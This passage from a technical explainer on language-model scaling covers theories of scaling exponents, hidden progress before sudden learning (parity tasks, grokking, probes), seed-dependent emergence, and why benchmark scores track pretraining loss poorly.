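A more detailed test used the loss at each context length separately. The theory predicts when each of these curves should start to bend and how low it should go, so all the curves should coincide after rescaling the amount of data by n^2β and the loss by n^γ. They coincided quite well, and on both datasets the match got visibly worse for values of β outside the measured range. LLaMA-style transformers trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves matched best with β around 0.65, for which the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but the measured loss still fit 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

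γ is very hard to measure directly from text, because almost any sequence of ten tokens is unique and counting what follows each one is useless. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated H(n) from the losses of their own trained models, which can overestimate it but not underestimate it. A developer with a new dataset would therefore have to train at least one good model before using the formula. The estimate seems to reflect the text rather than the model, since several architectures, including one that is not a transformer, gave consistent curves, as did a method that looks up matching passages. The formula's agreement with the measured losses is not automatic, because it relates two different slopes. One is how the loss of a single model falls with context, and the other is how the loss falls across models trained on more data. The two are linked by β, which can be measured without any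 training. The WikiText value of γ is weakly supported, because only the first three points of its curve had settled enough to use.

The models in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context, enough for a few sentences and a good deal of grammar. Current models accept 100,000 tokens or more. If the TinyStories value of β held, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data. That value may well not hold. In WikiText, correlations fade at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that, so according to the theory, the exponent should change once models can use longer contexts. For Cagnetta and colleagues, the most pressing question is whether their theory applies to the largest models.

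The theory also covers only training limited by data. It does not predict the size term, A/N^α, which is about as large as the data term when developers divide a compute budget well. It does not predict the constant that multiplies the power law either. Two models can have the same exponent but very different losses, so the theory could not have replaced OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.

### Measured exponents depend on the fit

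To test any of these theories, researchers need a reliable measurement of the exponent, and the value they get depends heavily on how they treat the irreducible loss. Suppose the true loss is 2 plus a reducible part that starts at 1 and falls with an exponent of 0.35. With ten times the data, the total falls from 3 to 2.45. A power law fitted to the total would have an exponent of only 0.09, although the reducible part fell by more than half.

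Barkeshli and colleagues found this problem in published work. Michaud and colleagues had fitted the Pythia losses without an irreducible term. When Barkeshli and colleagues added one, the size exponent nearly doubled and the fit improved by almost an order of magnitude. The new exponent implies that the quanta shrink roughly as k^−1.16 instead of k^−1.08. That is closer to the exponent of −1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured in the groups of tokens.

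A single exponent may also be too simple a target. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' runs with a separate curve for each model size. The data exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, and the curves matched the losses much better than the five-constant formula. A better match is expected because the separate curves have many more constants, but the spread in exponents suggests that the data exponent depends on model size.

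Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted both γ and the measured exponents to the total loss. The predicted and measured exponents would still agree. In their theory, the loss at D tokens equals the entropy at the usable context, and multiplying D by ten always multiplies that context by the same factor. γ and the loss exponent therefore differ by a factor of 2β with or without subtracting the irreducible loss, as long as both come from the same range of contexts. But 0.185 and 0.141 would describe how the total loss falls over that range. The exponents for the reducible loss would be larger, and the fitted lines would overstate the gains from much larger datasets, because the real curves flatten.

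### Power laws without power-law data

The kernel and quanta theories and the derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues all start from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a scaling law can arise without one. They generated sequences by a random walk on a network of 8,192 points joined at random by about 53,000 links. At each step, the walker moves to one of the current point's neighbours, of which there are about thirteen, all equally likely. The list of points it visits serves as the text. No point is much more common than the others, and correlations between distant steps fade exponentially, faster than any power law.

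The losses of small transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves with the same number of constants fitted worse, with squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data. When Barkeshli and colleagues used a smaller graph with about 1,000 points, the exponents were 0.67 and 0.68, so they depended on how much there was to learn as well as on the kind of data.

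A power law in D is unsurprising here. A program that only counted how often each point follows another would estimate each probability with an error proportional to D^−½. The excess loss grows with the square of this error, so it would fall as 1/D. A power law can therefore arise without any special structure in the data, but this doesn't explain why the transformers' exponent was 0.75 instead of 1.

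Cagnetta and colleagues describe improvement that comes from a longer usable context. In the random walk, the next step depends only on the current point, so a longer context would not help, and all the improvement comes from better estimates within the context the model already has. The two results are compatible, but the random walk shows that a power law in the loss is weak evidence for any particular theory. The value of the exponent is a better test.

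Barkeshli and colleagues also trained small transformers on text of increasing complexity. The simplest text was generated from a table of which token follows which in web pages. More complex text came from transformers with one or two layers that had been trained on web text. The size exponent fell from 0.98 for the table's text to 0.55 and 0.50 for the transformers' text, and it was also about 0.5 for real text. More complex data therefore made extra parameters less effective. The data exponent stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

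That last result seems to conflict with the idea that growing context sets the data exponent. In text generated from the table, only the previous token helps predict the next one, yet the loss fell with more data about as fast as it did for real text. This may be because the networks had only two layers and processed at most 50 tokens at a time. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to be limited by how well they use their context, not by its length. Experiments with deeper networks on the same series of texts could test this explanation.

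The exponent can also depend on how researchers set up the network. On real text, two-layer transformers had a size exponent of about 0.35 with the usual settings and about 0.5 with μP, the rule for adjusting learning rates to width. The two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length, and Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. If further work confirms it, no theory based on the data alone can predict the size exponent.

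One explanation attributes the power law to the network itself. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling a network's width halves this interference however common each feature is. As Cagnetta and colleagues note, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) showed that superposition can produce a power law in the loss even when the input features have no power-law structure.

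Doubling both the width and the depth of a transformer increases its number of parameters about eightfold. If the loss halves at the same time, the size exponent is 1/3, close to the 0.35 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted. The match could be a coincidence, because the same argument would give an exponent of 1/2 for a network that grows only in width.

### A theory of natural data

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues cited the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress but listed the prediction of scaling exponents as an open problem. They noted that the measured exponents do not appear to be simple fractions, which is a reason to doubt any argument that gives the same round number for every dataset. They think the decisive test of a theory is whether it can predict the exponents before anyone measures them.

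They list a theory of natural data as a separate open problem. Such a theory would identify which statistics of the data matter for learning, and whether these change during training or differ between models. The two numbers β and γ are a concrete proposal for which statistics determine one quantity, the data exponent, but they are very coarse. A collection of novels and a collection of legal contracts with the same β and γ would have the same predicted exponent, although models trained on them would learn quite different things.

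Sorscher and colleagues (2022) found that careful selection of training data can make the loss fall faster than a power law, both in theory and in practice. This is plausible under the quanta model, in which models need so much data because most new examples repeat common skills. A training set with more examples of rare skills would let a model learn them sooner.

For the same reason, Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when a model will acquire a skill from how often the skill helps to predict the training text. It is easy to count how often a word appears in that text, but much harder to count how often the ability to find a bug in a program would help to predict it. They tried to measure such frequencies by grouping tokens by gradient, but they describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

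## How single abilities are acquired during training

A model can acquire an ability suddenly without any visible change in its total loss. Suppose the ability to find a bug helps with one prediction in 100,000 and lowers the loss on each of those predictions by 2. Acquiring it all at once would lower the average loss by only 0.00002. A smooth loss curve can therefore contain many abrupt changes. Michaud and colleagues' networks, for example, learned each of 500 parity problems quite suddenly while their total loss fell smoothly. Researchers have mostly studied what happens before such a change in small networks trained on artificial tasks, where they know what the network has to learn.

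### Progress under a flat loss

One such task is the parity of a few bits among many, where the network is not told which bits count. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, gave this task to fifteen configurations of small networks. The inputs had up to 30 bits, two to four of which mattered, and every training step used fresh examples. For every configuration and batch size, some learning rate led at least a fifth of the runs to perfect accuracy. In almost all configurations, the error stayed near the level of guessing for a long time and then dropped quickly to zero. (In two of them, it fell steadily from the start.)

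Barak and colleagues concluded that the network makes steady progress toward finding the right bits, even though this progress does not show in the loss. If SGD searched at random, it would be equally likely to succeed on every try, so some runs would finish very early by luck. They ran a million trials and saw no early finishes.

The progress starts from a very weak signal. Take a single ReLU unit that reads 51 bits, each +1 or −1, with every weight set to 1. It switches on when more than half of the bits are +1. The label is the parity of four of the bits. If the loss simply rewards agreement between output and label, the slope for the weight on bit i is, apart from its sign, the average over all inputs of

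label × xᵢ × (1 if the unit is on, 0 if it is off)

If bit i is one of the four relevant bits, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves the parity of the other three. Otherwise the product is the parity of five bits. So the slope measures how strongly a majority vote among 51 bits correlates with the parity of three or five of them. Both correlations are tiny because a few bits have little influence on the vote, but the correlation is about 0.00115 for three bits and about 0.00007 for five. The push on the four relevant weights is therefore about sixteen times as large as on the others.

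A batch gives only a noisy estimate of these slopes. With B examples, the noise is about 0.7/√B, so about 380,000 examples are needed to reduce it to the size of the signal. If only two bits mattered, the signal would be 0.056, and 160 examples would be enough. In general, for n bits of which k matter, the signal shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2) and the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1), so each further relevant bit multiplies that number by roughly n. In the experiments, the waiting time on small problems also grew as a power of n that increased with k, though the exponent was worse on larger problems.

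A weak signal explains why learning takes so long but not why it finishes suddenly. To explain the suddenness, Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together. Each sum covers its own group of inputs, and each group contains one relevant bit. The slope for a relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights. With k = 3 and all three relevant weights equal to w, each grows at a rate of w². Starting from 0.01, w takes 50 units of time to reach 0.02, another 40 to reach 0.1, and only 9 more to reach 1. The part of the output that carries the right answer is w³, which is only 0.001 after 90 of the 99 units. Barak and colleagues proved that, with large groups and very small steps, such a network has an error of at least 49% for almost all of its training time.

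Barak and colleagues found that the network made progress even while its loss stayed flat. The largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value grew throughout this plateau, in a pattern that differed from training on pure noise. The length of the plateau depended mostly on the starting weights. Finishing times differed between runs with different starting weights, but were similar for runs that had the same starting weights and different examples. The first step of training therefore largely fixes when the loss will drop, although the timing looks random to someone who sees only the loss.

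The proof for ordinary networks covers fewer cases than the experiments. It requires specially chosen starting weights and a batch size that grows as n^k, while training worked in the experiments even with batches of one example.

### Intermediate steps

A function that depends on many bits can be easy to learn if learning each part helps the network learn the next. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) compares the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ with the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. Both depend on the same four bits, but to learn the single product the network has to find all four at once. With the staircase, the slope for z₁ is large from the start. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives it a strong slope for z₂, and the later terms do the same for z₃ and then z₄.

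Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the leap. A function can be written as a sum of products and built up one product at a time. Its leap is the largest number of new variables added at any one step, when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that, for d input bits, SGD takes on the order of d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. The table applies this to three functions of the same six bits, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

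| Function | Leap | Steps | With 100 input bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | d | 100 |

The second function contains everything in the first plus an extra term, yet SGD learns it about a million times faster. Kernel methods need on the order of d⁶ examples for all three functions, because their features are fixed and they cannot use learned features to build new ones.

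In one experiment, the target was the sum of four products, which multiplied the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 bits respectively. The error fell in four drops separated by plateaus. The plateaus were longer when the next product added more new bits, as the conjecture predicts.

The general statement remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for normally distributed inputs and networks with one hidden layer, trained one layer at a time with limits on the size of the weights. The theory also assumes that only a small, fixed number of variables matter and that each training step uses a new example. If large models learn in a similar way, how long a model takes to acquire an ability depends on what else is in the data. A model might learn a hard skill quickly from one body of text and never from another with the same number of examples of that skill, because only the first contains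 the easier skills that lead up to it. Nobody has a list of terms from which to calculate the leap for skills such as debugging.

### Learning the rule after memorising the examples

A network trained repeatedly on the same examples can memorise them first and learn the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Grokking*, using small datasets generated by mathematical rules, and the phenomenon is now named after the paper. The networks took longer to generalise when they had less data.

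Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail what happens during the delay. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

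The finished network adds numbers by adding angles. It turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed frequency, and adding the angles for a and b takes care of the wrapping, because a full turn leads back to the start. For every possible answer c, the network computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is largest when c is the right answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores 1.4.

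Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to measure how much of the method the network had learned at earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. From then until pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the restricted loss started to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to rely on the frequencies. The test loss dropped only in the last phase, up to pass 14,000, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. By the time of this sudden improvement, the network had already built the general method.

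Weight decay appears to drive the whole process, since the general method works with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the network never generalised. With enough training data, the delay before generalising disappeared, and training and test loss fell together. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the mechanisms inside networks, the size of the starting weights controls whether the delay occurs. So grokking depends on the set-up of a run as much as on the difficulty of the task.

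Researchers cannot use the measures as an early warning without the finished network. Nanda and colleagues had to analyze that network to find the five frequencies, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict when the drop will come. According to the review, researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of the run.

Theory has nevertheless predicted some new effects. Varma and colleagues (2023) treat grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism that differ in how efficiently they use the weights. They predicted from this, and then observed, that a network can lose the general rule after learning it and that delayed generalisation can stop at partial accuracy.

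### Quiet features

Hidden progress of this kind can occur without repeated examples. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a graph, and showed them each example at most once. On six tasks, the loss hardly improved over a wide range of compute and then dropped steeply.

To look for progress while the loss was flat, Naidu and colleagues chose intermediate quantities that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition. For each quantity they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the quantity from the network's internal values. Probes could predict several of these quantities before the loss dropped, so they called them quiet features. Other quantities became predictable only during or after the drop. The quantities did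 not always become predictable in the order in which the algorithm computes them.

A probe could find a quantity that the network does not use to produce its answers. To check this, Naidu and colleagues erased the direction that the probe had found and measured the loss again. When the networks added 16-bit numbers, erasing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. Erasing another quiet feature, the next bit of the first number, had no effect with 16-bit numbers but raised the loss to 0.79 with 32-bit ones. The addition networks had already learned the task, so the result shows that they use the carry, but not that learning it early caused the drop in loss.

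Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing. A network that gets only some of the carries right will still make mistakes in the sum. That would make the total loss a poor guide to how close a model is to a new ability. Probes might be a better guide, but researchers have to know which quantities to look for. Many of the quiet features also became harder to read again after the loss dropped, perhaps because the networks had switched to a different method.

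### Two clusters of outcomes

The starting weights can also determine whether a network acquires an ability at all. On some tests, the score stays low and then rises steeply at a certain model size, which researchers call emergence. They usually plot these scores using one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models at each size, changing only the random seed, and found that such a jump can be partly due to chance.

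Zhao and colleagues' main task was adding long numbers. They trained small transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they had the models write the answer backwards and gave them hints marking each digit's position. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They trained 200 models of each size, and at many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low.

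As the models got larger, the share that scored above 20% increased gradually, and so did the average score of those models. But the most common score stayed low as long as the models scoring 20% or less were the larger cluster, then jumped to a high value. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably see a similar jump.

Training only one model at each size can give misleading results, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, and a researcher trains one model at each. There is a 57% chance that the results switch exactly once, from failure to success. The switch could come after any of the first four sizes, although the chance of success rises by the same amount each time. In most of the remaining cases, a model succeeds at one size and another fails at a larger size.

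Real thresholds exist too. On the addition task, some models succeeded with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, but none succeeded with fewer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. Most models only began to succeed at larger sizes, so someone with a single series of runs would overestimate how large a model has to be.

For the second task, counting from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models at each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. As the networks got wider, the average score first fell and then rose. The share of successful runs, those scoring above 50%, also fell and recovered, but the scores of those runs improved throughout. A test score that gets worse with size may therefore mean that fewer runs learn the right method, rather than that the method works less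 well in larger models.

All-or-nothing scoring can itself create sudden jumps, a point of dispute in research on emergence. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues also recorded a measure that changes continuously, the loss on the worst token of each answer, and still found the clusters.

A third experiment tested how models learn to form English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front. A model might instead learn to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, "doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. Of 80 six-layer models trained on the same mixture of sentences, most followed the correct rule on every test sentence, while some never did. Three-layer models mostly followed the correct rule on about 70% of test sentences, so they followed neither rule consistently. The larger models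 were more consistent, but the rule they learned depended on the random seed.

### A test with language models

Training a language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two already trained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

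With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero, well below the 25% that guessing would give, because they did not produce an answer in the required form. With 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. The larger model made the transition with fewer questions. At 10%, all its runs were already at or above the guessing level. (For the larger model's results across different mixtures, Zhao and colleagues had only 20 runs each.)

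The runs also formed clusters when compared by their loss on the MMLU questions instead of their accuracy. For the smaller model at 10%, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses had a single peak (p < 0.001). At 5%, clusters appeared in the loss but not in the accuracy, because all the models in them scored near zero. However, the training losses of the 80 runs had a single, smooth peak, so their overall distribution did not show that the runs had split into two groups on MMLU.

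These results are limited by the small size of the addition, counting and grammar models. The Qwen runs shared almost all of their pretraining, so they do not show how much independently trained models would differ. Much of the Qwen result also concerns whether a model answers in the right format, which is a more modest ability than solving the problem. Still, for an ability with outcomes like these, the correct forecast at a given size is a probability of success and an expected score for successful runs. A single run cannot provide either, and three are little better. If 30% of runs succeed, three runs have a 34% chance of all failing.

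### Differences between full training runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public comparison of complete training runs, covers 50 runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Test scores were similar across seeds except in two runs, both at the largest size. The loss had also spiked during training in those two runs.

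Across sizes and seeds, the models began to answer better than chance after about 1,000 training steps. Other researchers had found that language models develop induction heads at around this point. These are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that such core functions appear at a consistent stage of training.

However, models with similar scores often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between models trained with different seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5. If the models chose each of four answers equally often, two models would agree on about 63% of the questions. On the hardest tests, every model did no better than guessing, so these runs do not show whether seeds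 would split into clusters on difficult abilities.

There is less evidence from larger models, and the results depend on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different random seeds. Accuracy on several tests varied greatly between seeds, even when the data was in the same order and only the starting weights differed. The loss on Wikipedia text and the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, were relatively stable.

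Averages over many tests vary much less than scores on a single test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On a single grammar test, their scores differed by up to 1.6 points, enough to change the apparent effect of the training method under study from −0.3 to +0.9. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports even closer averages, between 55.5 and 55.7, for three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model that shared the first 90% of their training and differed only in the data for the last 10%. These versions could not differ in anything that was fixed before they split.

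The stable averages are consistent with the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, because an average over ten tests moves by only two points if the score on one test changes by twenty. A rare outcome can also easily be absent from a handful of seeds. If one run in ten acquires some ability, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will acquire it, and a 35% chance that none of ten will. Nobody has published hundreds of complete runs of a large language model, so it is unknown how many of its abilities depend on the seed. A developer who trains a large model once sees a single outcome, and can estimate its odds only from many smaller models, whose odds may be different.

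## From loss to test scores

Even for an ability that every run acquires, forecasting a test score takes one more step than forecasting the loss, and most forecasts of capabilities fail at that step. The extra step is converting the model's probabilities into marks. Marking can hide gradual progress, and it can depend on probabilities that don't enter the loss. Researchers have found ways to improve the forecasts, but each requires extra information, such as scores on other tests or results from the first part of the training run.

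### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to emergence in language models, which they defined as performance that is random up to a certain scale and well above random after it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this definition and gives examples that include multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks. Emergence makes forecasting difficult because researchers can't tell from chance-level scores when performance will improve.

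A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps could come from the way researchers scored the answers. They argued that nonlinear or discontinuous measures make abilities seem to emerge, whereas linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change, in a passage that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reduces the argument to a power. Suppose an answer has n tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

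| Probability of getting each token right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Score on whole answers | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. A model at 0.70 would get fewer than one answer in a thousand right, so on a 100-question test it would most likely score zero, the same as a model that had learned nothing. If the test gave credit for each correct token, the same models would show steady progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

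### What the reply leaves unexplained

Smooth progress can therefore produce a jump in the score, but some jumps have another cause. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that genuine discontinuities could exist. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for them in the multiple-choice test MMLU and in C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. The answer to such a question can be a single letter, so there is no long chain of tokens to create a jump. Besides marking answers right or wrong, they used two continuous measures, one of which was the probability of the right answer. All three measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain threshold.

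One possible explanation is that a model first has to learn how multiple-choice questions work, for instance that a letter stands for the option printed next to it. Until then, its knowledge of the subject cannot raise the score. Scoring also doesn't explain why training runs that differ only in random seed can fall into two clusters, because Zhao and colleagues found the clusters in continuous measures too.

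Even where the reply is right, forecasters still have to convert the smooth quantity back into a score, because people care about whole answers. A program with one wrong token may not run. The conversion magnifies small errors. If a forecaster predicts a probability of 0.95 per token, give or take 0.02, the score on 20-token answers could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The formula is also only approximate, because mistakes aren't independent. A model that gets an early step of a calculation wrong will probably get the later ones wrong too.

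### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests don't require long answers, but their scores are hard to predict for another reason. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found it in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* by following the calculation from loss to accuracy one step at a time, using twelve common tests and five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters.

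The calculation starts with the loss on the right answer to one question. Taking the exponential of minus the loss gives the probability of that answer among everything the model could have written. The next step ignores everything except the options on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

share of the right answer = p(right) / (p(right) + sum of p(wrong) over the wrong options)

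Finally, the question counts as right if no option has a larger share than the correct one. Some researchers prefer the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the shares and their ideal values, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better.

An invented question with four options shows what can go wrong. The three models below get steadily better at predicting the right answer.

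| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong option | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the right option | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Share of the right option | 40% | 33% | 57% |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Result | right | wrong | right |

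The loss falls at each step, but the medium model gets the question wrong because one tempting wrong answer has gained probability faster than the right one. The Brier score also gets worse, even though it is continuous. With four options, the model is certain to be right if the right answer's share of the probability is above 50%, and certain to be wrong if it is below 25%. In between, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options, which the loss on the right answer does not measure.

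Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link with scale. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by score and their ranking by compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. After the rescaling step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score changed little, but right-or-wrong marks lowered the correlations further. Part of this last drop is unavoidable, because many models tie when a mark has only two possible values. The other tests showed similar patterns.

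Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents don't cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can flip a result or have no effect, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the right one. A forecaster would therefore need a separate prediction for each option of each question, not just the average probability of wrong answers. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which helps somewhat, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit curves to these probabilities well enough to extrapolate them.

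### How often scores follow the loss

In practice, many researchers skip the individual questions and fit a curve from the average loss to the test score. A common choice is

score = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on some fixed validation text and a, b and c are constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. They took the published results of Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks, and sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly in the way the formula requires.

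The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. On some, larger models did worse, and on others the scores changed direction as models grew. Some tasks improved overall but very noisily, and some had no visible trend. The last group followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep, as in emergence.

The figure of 39% depends on what counts as predictable. An S-shaped curve is regular, and a forecaster who has seen its lower bend may be able to extend it. A task may also show no trend only because the models tested were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first collection of models but not in the second, because the second collection's losses covered too narrow a range. So the result doesn't show that 61% of tasks are unpredictable in principle, but a researcher who applies the usual formula to a new task without checking will probably be wrong about the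 shape of its curve.

Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the validation text could reverse which models looked better. Losses on two different training sets aren't comparable, so researchers measure all models on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better at a given loss on C4 text. With loss measured on program code instead, the C4 models looked better. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models followed the same curve with C4 as the validation text, but the C4 models looked far better with code.

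A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code and C4 contains very little. If a RedPajama model and a C4 model have the same loss on code, the C4 model has probably reached it by being better at language in general, so it does better on a test of everyday English.

How scores change with loss also depends on the details of the test. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a study by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), who used some of the same training text but different architectures, prompts and question formats. Lourie and colleagues calculated the loss on C4 for 200 of that study's saved models and compared the two studies' curves. Scores on three of the ten tasks followed different patterns in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, for example, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer options. Lourie and colleagues left another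 task out of their analysis because the software used in the earlier study contained the wrong answers for it.

Their evidence comes from only two projects. They expect that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable, much as training went from notoriously difficult to routine. Average scores may already be easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues' finding that scores combined over dozens of tests follow clearer trends than scores on single tests.

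### Same data, same loss, similar results

Much of this disorder comes from comparing models trained on different data. Several groups have found that two models with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar test scores, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the training set-up at a time and examined more than 6,000 saved models to see which changes altered the relation between the loss on general text and the loss on test questions. They measured the loss on test questions using only the right answers.

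For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed

test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that such models could reach on the text and the test, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the size of the model, the length of its context, the learning rate, its schedule or the weight decay left the curve where it was. A different tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, mattered little. So did switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way.

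The following models all had about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted text.

| Training data | Network | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
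| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

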